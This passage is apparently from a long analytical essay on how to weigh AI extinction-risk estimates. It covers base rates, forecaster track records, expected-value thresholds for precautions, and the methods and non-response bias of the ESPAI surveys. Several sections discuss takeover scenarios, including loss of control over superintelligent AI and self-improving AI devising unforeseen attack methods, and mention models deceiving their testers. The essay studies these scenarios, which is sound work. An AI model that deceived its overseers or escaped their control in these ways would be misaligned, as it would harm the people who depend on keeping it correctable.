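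One reason to start from a low base rate is that the inside view involves imagining how a disaster might unfold, and a vivid story tends to seem more probable than it is. Kokotajlo describes answering a series of online questions about the probability of extinction from various causes and noticing that his answers were going to add up to more than 100%, though each had presumably seemed reasonable by itself. Starting from a base rate would have prevented this error, and it also guards against the hedgehog's habit of predicting too much change. Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did give lower extinction estimates than the specialists.

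The answer depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster chooses. Suppose she instead counts twenty technologies that well-informed people once feared might destroy humanity, none of which did. The same formula now gives 1/22, or about 4.5%, more than a hundred times the first figure. If she averages the two she gets 2.3%, but her method gives her no way to decide whether they deserve equal weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Kokotajlo quotes, uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side insists on its own set of precedents.

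### Whether the record carries over

A more basic problem with precedents is that forecasters can learn little about a century with machines more capable than people from three thousand centuries without them. That history is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only look back on it if humanity has not gone extinct. Yudkowsky argues that when it is unclear which similarities are relevant, a forecaster has to reason about causes instead of relying on precedents.

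Defenders of base rates answer that people call every situation unprecedented. Commentators called the situation in Syria unprecedented, and historical averages were still useful in the tournament. Defenders also point out that the method allows causal reasoning when forecasters adjust the base rate. This reply is fair, but forecasts about AI depend almost entirely on that adjustment. Whether the evidence justifies adjusting by a factor of 30 or 300 depends on how AI systems behave and how people will manage them, and nobody has scored superforecasters on such judgements.

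Their record comes from much shorter questions, which stayed open for about three and a half months on average and 418 days at most. Each time a question closed, the forecasters saw their new scores. Short questions and regular scores help forecasters learn, but a forecast for 2100 offers neither. Tetlock himself writes that the accuracy of the experts in his 2005 study fell towards chance about five years out. His first piece of advice to forecasters is not to waste effort on questions so hard to predict that even elaborate models do no better than chance, and a question about 2100 might well be one of them.

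Kokotajlo replies that the habits seem to be general ways of finding the truth rather than tricks for short-term political questions. People who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, and superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. *Long range subjective probability*, a later study using Tetlock's old forecasts, extends the test to decades, but only for slow-moving matters such as national borders.

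The tournament also had few questions about very unlikely events. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Researchers later found that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest five or ten percentage points made them less accurate, so the fine distinctions were informative. But someone who can tell 60% from 70% may not be able to tell 0.1% from 1%, which is the kind of difference that matters in the dispute over extinction.

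Generalists may also miss that a trend is about to change. The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed thought it fairly easy to predict that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper, but very hard to predict the appearance of a new technology. An AI researcher might recognise an early result as the start of something new while a generalist was still extrapolating the old trend. Updating in small steps would lengthen the delay. A forecaster who starts at 0.1% and raises the odds by half with each piece of news needs twelve pieces to pass 10%.

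Tetlock's answer is that generalists can use the specialists' work. Hedgehogs do the deep thinking and build detailed theories, and foxes compare those theories and turn them into probabilities. This works when the generalist can tell a sound technical argument from a poor one, which Goldman's novice also found difficult. For machine learning, technicalities and colleagues suggest recruiting competent researchers who are keen on forecasting and selecting among them by their forecasting scores. They are only 40% confident that this would be better than relying on generalists, and the researchers' forecasts of extinction itself would still be unscored.

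## The case for judging the arguments and setting the numbers aside

Nobody has scored AI researchers' or superforecasters' predictions about anything resembling human extinction, so a reader may decide to ignore both groups' figures and judge their reasons instead. People who agree on little else about AI recommend this. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can currently give a probability of extinction that should influence policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, thinks a careful outsider can sometimes tell that the experts are wrong.

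In September 2026, one researcher's estimate set off a public argument about relying on expert opinion. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, wrote on X that the technology might wipe out humanity. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes a follow-up in which he said that current models pose low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising from systems that improve themselves.

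When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton about the figure, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). These remarks are compatible if he meant only that he couldn't rule out 10%. But then he might have said the same of 3% or 30%, and viewers learned less from his answer than they probably thought.

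Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that listeners take such a figure for an evidence-based expert estimate when it is only a personal degree of belief. He doesn't object to warnings but thinks they don't need a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, but she gives the deadline as 2030, and a summary above the L.A. Times article says "this decade". Both versions cut the period by more than half but keep the same percentage, which makes the claim far more alarming than the one Hubinger made.

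### Why the numbers may have no basis

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a theory or her record of good judgement. They find that all three are missing for extinction from AI.

An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it compares him with, but that is accurate enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro resembles other failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether developers can build superintelligent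 AI or would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help researchers calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to make world agriculture collapse. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs as much as the brain, but even a correct estimate would not help predict whether people would keep control.

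Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster who has neither precedents nor a theory. If someone who had predicted elections accurately announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe him, because skill at predicting elections has no bearing on aliens. They also argue that people can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she habitually exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, each would need about a hundred million.

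These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and by a rough calculation about a hundred thousand questions are enough. A test with only such rare events would need about a thousand. We can therefore detect exaggeration where we can study rare events by the thousand, as in insurance, but not for extinction, which has no comparable cases.

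Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so their argument shows that the estimates have a very weak basis rather than none. Their discussion of bias is deliberately one-sided. They point out that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a sound principle for governments, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how large the danger is.

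### When intuition deserves trust

Without precedents or a theory, a forecaster relies largely on intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein ask when a professional's intuition is worth trusting. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who could tell that a building was about to collapse, and other researchers in his tradition had studied nurses who recognised dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He remained just as sure after the training school's results showed that these assessments were nearly worthless.

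Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. The nurse notices a sign and knows what it means because she remembers earlier babies. For this to work, the same signs must usually precede the same outcomes. She also needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Share prices fail the first condition, because any public information that could predict them has already affected the price. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasts fail this condition too, and ask how anyone could know what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

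Forecasts of extinction clearly fail the feedback condition, but it is less certain that they fail the regularity condition. There may be reliable signs that a developer is about to lose control of a superintelligent system, but nobody has been able to learn them because no such system has existed. The outcome also depends on the reactions of governments and rival companies, which look very much like the political developments that Kahneman and Klein consider unpredictable.

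Hubinger gets rapid feedback about current models, which he considers low-risk, but his 10% mostly concerns systems nobody has built. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers only some of a professional's tasks. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Professionals find it hard to tell where their skill ends, because confidence often depends on how coherent a story is rather than on the quality of the evidence. So when Coxon says that the people building AI earnestly fear it, readers should believe him, but their sincerity is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

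The same test counts against a sceptic who simply feels that the risk is zero. It applies less well to an explicit argument, because other people can examine the steps and developers get feedback on some of them, such as whether a model trained in a certain way will deceive its testers.

### What an outsider can judge for herself

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, attacks the kind of modesty that Lewis recommends. He suggests that before overruling an institution, an outsider should ask whether anyone who spotted its mistakes could gain by correcting them. In the stock market, thousands of well-paid professionals can profit by correcting a wrong price, so an amateur who thinks she has found a mispriced Microsoft share is almost certainly wrong.

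At the Bank of Japan, by contrast, a serious mistake could last for years. Yudkowsky believed that the bank was creating too little money and holding back the whole economy. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and outside critics could neither overrule them nor make money from knowing better, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. Yudkowsky took the criticism from economists. He found their logic sound as far as he could follow it, and knew that some of them had made accurate predictions before. Soon afterwards the bank changed course, and an economy that had been shrinking grew by 2.3%.

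He admits that he chose a favourable example. He had also been badly wrong about the causes of obesity, and had lost a bet about how fast AI would improve. Nobel laureates had made the same criticism of the Bank of Japan, so the story mainly shows that an outsider can sometimes choose correctly between experts who disagree, which is the task Goldman's novice faces.

Yudkowsky's test gives little reason to trust a survey median on extinction the way one trusts a share price, because nobody gets rich by correcting the median and a bet on extinction can never pay the winner. But this doesn't make an outsider's estimate any better. Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a review of Yudkowsky's book, says that people who claim to see such failures should have decent evidence that they are above average.

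Feeling above average is poor evidence of being above average. Yudkowsky quotes an advocate of modesty on the Dunning–Kruger study, in which people guessed how well they had done on a test. Those in the bottom half thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, and those in the top half about 70%. The mathematician Timothy Gowers shows how a very able person can make this mistake. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers recalls a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in which he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers now regards this as a beginner's objection, which people who have studied the subject can answer, though there are further replies to that answer. He has since read much more and is worried enough to want many people working on the problem, but is still too uncertain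 to recommend a position.

His experience suggests that a reader who accepts or rejects the case for catastrophe should be able to give the best-known objection to her view and say what is wrong with it. If she can't, she probably hasn't studied the arguments enough to overrule anyone.

Readers can judge some of the arguments in the September dispute without relying on the numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that scientific claims must be falsifiable, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Taken literally, her demand rules out almost any probability for a single event. If humanity is alive in 2036, for example, Hubinger can say he always thought survival was more likely.

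The demand for evidence is more useful when applied to the steps by which AI is supposed to kill people. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. He points out that making a pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and conditions, and that even though blueprints for chemical weapons are on the internet, the weapons remain rare because governments control the supplies. Khlaaf adds that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replies that these details don't matter, because an AI that had improved itself far enough would find methods nobody has imagined.

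A reader without technical training can see what is right in this reply. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat her. But she has good evidence that grandmasters beat amateurs, while Soares has to assume that AI will gain a similar advantage in laboratories and factories, and Xing doubts that assumption. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how far self-improvement will go. Evidence on that is starting to appear, and Hubinger says that self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected. If companies publish their measurements, outsiders can check that claim much sooner than they can check his 10% estimate.

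### Whether a decision implies a probability

The hardest objection to setting the numbers aside is that governments must decide anyway, and that whatever they do implies some view of the risk. This turns Grace's point about unavoidable guesses into arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes a precaution, *r* the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the precaution. By expected value, the precaution is worth taking if

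*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*r* × *L*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 trillion. Safety inspections that cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A moratorium on AI development that costs $50 trillion and removes half the risk would be worthwhile only if that probability is above 10%.

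A government that accepts these figures and refuses the moratorium is acting as if the risk were below 10%. Judging the arguments also implies a probability. Even a reader who is 95% sure that the case for catastrophe fails, but would put the risk at 20% if it holds, is left with a risk of at least 1%. The objection is therefore correct, but the decision shows only whether the government puts the risk above or below a threshold. It would refuse the moratorium at either 0.01% or 9%. A risk researcher writing in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such thresholds first, because people care about the probability of doom only when it affects particular decisions.

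Some people would give the warning in words instead. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. One listener may take "meaningful" to be 1% and another 30%, and they could disagree about the moratorium without knowing why. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recount this, take it as a sign that numbers mislead people, but if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their essay by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others track who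 predicts AI progress accurately.

Some decisions are the same over a wide range of estimates. The inspections are worth their cost at the survey's median of 10%, and also at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but they also require that a policy be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replies that uncertainty applies in both directions, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. He is right that the requirement is one-sided. A government that applied it to every policy would give no weight to extinction. Inspections with no other benefit, for example, would fail it even though they are worth their cost at every estimate above 0.1%.

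Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state must not impose heavy burdens on people for reasons it can't justify to them. This is a serious reason to refuse a moratorium, but a government that refuses for this reason is still taking a chance that the risk is low.

Another reply is to replace the single number with a range. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, someone who can't choose between estimates may hold all the values from, say, 1% to 25%, without treating any as likelier than the rest. One option is clearly better than another only if it is better at every value in the range. The inspections pass this test, but the moratorium is worse than doing nothing at 1% and better at 25%, so choosing between the moratorium and doing nothing requires a further rule.

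A common cautious rule is to compare the options in the worst case. At 25%, the top of the range, doing nothing has an expected loss of $250 trillion. The moratorium costs $50 trillion and leaves an expected loss of $125 trillion, so the rule favours it by $250 trillion to $175 trillion. If the range stopped at 5%, the totals would be $50 trillion for doing nothing and $75 trillion for the moratorium, and the rule would favour doing nothing. People who have stopped arguing about the best estimate would then have to argue about where the range ends, with no better evidence than before.

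In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates instead uses a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value. His best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, but he thinks single averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. However, an immediate decision by expected value depends only on the average. Someone who gives even odds to a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 20% should act as if the risk were about 10%, which is almost exactly the threshold for the moratorium. The distribution shows her that research could settle the matter, because either figure alone would give a clear answer. If she has time, she should pay for that research before deciding.

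None of these methods gives *r*, the share of the risk that a precaution would remove. For an asteroid, the risk if people do nothing is well defined. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, since companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. If they are right, *r* is negative and no value of *p* could justify the moratorium. A reader who accepts Hubinger's 10% therefore still has to judge an argument about what companies and governments would do under a moratorium.

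## How the largest surveys of machine-learning researchers are run and what they found

Most of the evidence on what AI researchers think comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Only about a tenth of the researchers invited to the latest round answered, so the survey's 10% median may not describe the field if their views differ from those of the researchers who didn't answer.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

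AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so AI Impacts finds its experts in lists of conference authors. The early rounds used two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). They email every recent author at these venues whose address they can find, about 20,000 people in 2023. Under this rule they can't pick researchers whose opinions they already know, and like-minded colleagues can't pass the survey around.

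The invitation gives the topic (in 2023, "the future of AI progress") without mentioning risk. It links to earlier rounds, but the linked pages mostly discuss when AI will reach various milestones. The organisers announce the survey in advance, pay respondents (usually $50) and send many reminders. In 2022, the reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% after the first invitations to about 17% by the end.

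Before a round begins, trial respondents take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means and how they reach their answers. If several took "disempowerment" to mean unemployment, for example, the organisers would know to reword the question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which allows comparison between rounds.

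The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is too short to answer every question, so each respondent gets a random selection. Everyone gets one question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, everyone also gets one of three versions of the question about human extinction or disempowerment. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version, 661 answered one about humans failing to control AI, and 655 answered one about the next hundred years. Because respondents get a version at random, each group should resemble the whole sample, apart from sampling error.

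In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, and 95% answered whichever version of the extinction question they received. Some critics, confused by this design, concluded that most respondents had refused to answer the extinction question. The complaint about small numbers is fairer for 2022, when only 149 people answered the general version. Even if those 149 had been a random sample of researchers, the share giving a probability of at least 10% would have had a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

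### What the four rounds found

The 2022 and 2023 figures come mainly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's report on the results. For 2016 and 2022, the number of people invited is an estimate, calculated by dividing the number of respondents by the response rate.

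| Round | Invited | Respondents | Response rate | Median on the extinction questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | under 2,400 | 352 | above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 entered the analysis | 10% | 10% on the general version |

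AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right because the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The organisers discarded 472 of the 2,052 responses (23%) in 2024 because, according to Portfolio, they had invited those people by mistake. AI Impacts has criticised a rival survey for apparently excluding 20% of its completed questionnaires, and its own exclusions raise the same question of whether the excluded people would have changed the results.

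The mean answer to the general version in December 2024 was 18.3%, well above the median of 10%, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median on the general version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this probably overstates how much more worried researchers became. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the share giving at least 10% was about 47% across the three versions in 2023 and 51% a year later. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half the respondents give at least 10%.

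Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, so it did not reflect this sizeable fall, and in the next round it exaggerated a small rise.

In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

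Respondents worry more about other dangers than about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% and 43% said the same of two scenarios involving AI systems with the wrong goals. Most respondents (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about how fast AI should advance. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most hopeful, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

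Newspapers often shorten the survey's main result to a 10% chance of extinction, but the survey doesn't ask respondents to separate extinction from permanent disempowerment, and they may mostly have other catastrophes in mind. Katja Grace writes for AI Impacts that some respondents mentioned different disasters in their written comments, and that researchers she meets often seem more concerned about outcomes other than extinction.

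### How far non-response could distort the result

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much a self-selected group's opinions can differ. It put a slightly altered version of ESPAI's general question to the audience at a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

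A simple calculation shows how wrong ESPAI could be in the worst case. Let *s* be the share of invited researchers who reply and *a* the share of those who give at least 10%. Let *b* be the share of the non-respondents who would have given at least 10% if they had replied. The share among everyone invited is then

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In 2024, about 10% of the researchers invited answered, and 51% of those gave a probability of 10% or more. That is about 5% of everyone invited. Nobody knows how many of the non-respondents would have given 10% or more, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of them would have, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

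Inviting more people would not narrow this range, because its width depends only on the proportion who don't reply. If AI Impacts had invited 200,000 researchers and received 20,000 replies, the range would still be 5% to 95%. The 2023 round had a higher response rate, and its range was about 7% to 92%. The median is even less certain, because when fewer than half of the people invited respond, the true median could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%.

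The same calculation would discredit almost every survey of professionals. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. At that rate, the unknown answers of nonrespondents still leave a range 74 percentage points wide. The analysis predicts a response rate of about 10% for surveys that invite as many people as ESPAI's recent ones.

The extremes of the range also require very unusual patterns of response. For the true share to be near 5%, nearly every researcher who puts the risk at 10% or more would have to have replied. If these researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, with response rates of 15% and 7.5%, about 34% of everyone invited would put the risk at 10% or more. If they were three times as likely to reply, the figure would be about 26%. Even a strong bias of this kind would leave a large minority of AI researchers who take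 the danger seriously.

The 10% median is much more sensitive to who replied. If researchers who would put the risk at 10% or higher were only a tenth more likely to reply than the rest, they would make up about 49% of everyone invited, and the median for that whole group would be below 10%.

### Evidence about the people who did not reply

Most non-respondents never saw a question. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of the people who looked at the survey in 2023, or roughly 490, left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. The other 17,000 or so non-respondents decided from the invitation, which did not mention risk. Their views on extinction could have influenced that decision only indirectly, for example if they recognised the organisers or if worried researchers are keener to talk about the future of AI.

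In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Grace argues that if questions about extinction put sceptics off, many would have quit on reaching them. She also considers the worst case, in which the people who left early or skipped the extinction question were the least worried. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

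This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents finished. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the true median would be at roughly the 31st percentile of the recorded answers. The people who left early probably shifted the median less than that, because the general version had the same 5% median in 2023, when hardly anyone left early.

For the 2023 round, the organisers looked up public information about many of the people who hadn't replied. Most demographic groups had responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the overall rate. The women who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers were women, so correcting the imbalance could not change any percentage in the results by more than about three points. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were also less likely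 to respond, at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher risk estimates than others, so their lower response rate made the field look slightly less worried than it is.

Similar response rates across demographic groups are only indirect evidence that worried researchers weren't overrepresented, because a survey can have the right mix of men, women and nationalities and still attract the more worried members of each group. It is more helpful to know that the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. Researchers who work on AI safety may well have been keener to take part, but they can't be the reason the median was 5%, since it stays the same without them.

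That evidence doesn't cover researchers who ignored the survey because the subject bored them. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly suspects that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey and would have answered differently. The group of respondents who had thought little about advanced AI could also be missing people who consider speculation about it a waste of time.

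*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different possibility, that such surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. It isn't obvious how that would affect the risk estimates, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may expect both larger benefits and larger dangers.

Some researchers refuse to take part on principle. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded, and only twelve used it. Two of them objected to the likely consequences of the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. A tiny informal poll suggested that objections like these might explain about 10% of non-responses, though Grace thinks the true figure is lower and that the effect would be small in any case.

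The effect would be small for most purposes. Suppose that 10% of the non-respondents refused for such reasons and would all have put the risk below 10%, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The share of invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would then fall from 51% to about 46%, which is enough to bring the median back below 10%.

The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, and the estimates rose by only a few percentage points. A slightly different mix of respondents could explain some of that increase.

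Grace suggests a better test, which is to offer some researchers much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. Suppose a randomly chosen group were offered $500 and 40% replied. If their estimates matched those of the other respondents, it would be hard to argue that researchers who are reluctant to respond are much less worried. Until someone runs such a test, the survey is good evidence that a substantial share of AI authors see a serious risk, but weak evidence that the typical author would say 10% rather than 5%.

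### Suspicion of the organisers

The 2023 round drew criticism, including in Scientific American, and some critics distrust the survey's organisers as well as its sample. Grace and colleagues name their funders as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. These critics suspect that the organisers want alarming results to please their funders and may adjust the survey to get them.

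In AI Impacts' account of the methods, Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to flatter anyone. Much of the funding goes to respondents, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias while trying to introduce it by other means.

This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but a weaker one to the worry that people who already believe AI is dangerous will ask the questions that interest them, even without pressure from funders. The better protection is that the organisers have published the full set of questions and the anonymised answers from 2022 and 2023, so outsiders can look for slanted wording or redo the analysis. Half of the respondents in 2023 also saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

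Another worry is that the organisers' names attract people who share their concerns. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under several combinations of affiliations and logos, including Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. Some invitations carried no affiliation. She saw no consistent difference in response rates. She admits this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time and sending it to small batches of people. Even a careful comparison of response rates could not have ruled out this bias, because two logos could draw equal numbers of replies from people with quite different opinions.

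The 2016 results are more reassuring on this point. AI Impacts was almost unknown then, so few recipients could have recognised it, yet the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the same as in 2022 and 2023. Recognition still seems uncommon, as only four respondents in 2024 mentioned Grace by name in their written comments.

### Researchers at the frontier companies

Sampling from conference authors leaves a gap that a higher response rate would not close. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies have published less and less at these conferences. Their researchers see new systems first, which gives them some of the most relevant technical knowledge.

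It is hard to say whether including more company researchers would raise or lower the estimates. Those who speak in public are often alarmed, but they are far from a random sample. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report from SMARTmania, describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the videos, found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented among them.

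ESPAI avoids that kind of selection, but it is slow. Its latest answers were 21 months old when they came out in September 2026. They date from well before that summer's hacking incident at OpenAI and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and nobody has yet asked a comparable sample of researchers whether those events changed their minds.

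## How wording and answer format change the estimates

Even if every AI researcher in the world answered ESPAI, the results would depend on how the organisers worded the questions. The organisers give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions. Psychologists call such a difference a framing effect.

### Tasks and occupations

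The survey's largest framing effect is on estimates of when machines will be able to do everything people do. Some respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimate when full automation of labour (FAOL) will arrive, meaning that developers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups are told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

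The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Round | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In December 2024, researchers asked about tasks expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 18 years, and researchers asked about occupations expected full automation of labor (FAOL) in 74. These answers are very hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and cutting. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the surgeon's. So if there is an even chance of HLMI by 2042, there should be at least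 an even chance of FAOL by then. FAOL might even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

Deciding what to do next and coping with surprises are also tasks, so they don't show that the surgeon's job is more than a list of tasks. It is hard to think of anything else in the job that would take another 56 years.

No respondent answered both questions, so the gap between the estimates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could account for part of the gap if many respondents in the FAOL group thought a war or a long ban on AI research fairly likely. The second difference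 is that the FAOL group, before giving a date, estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

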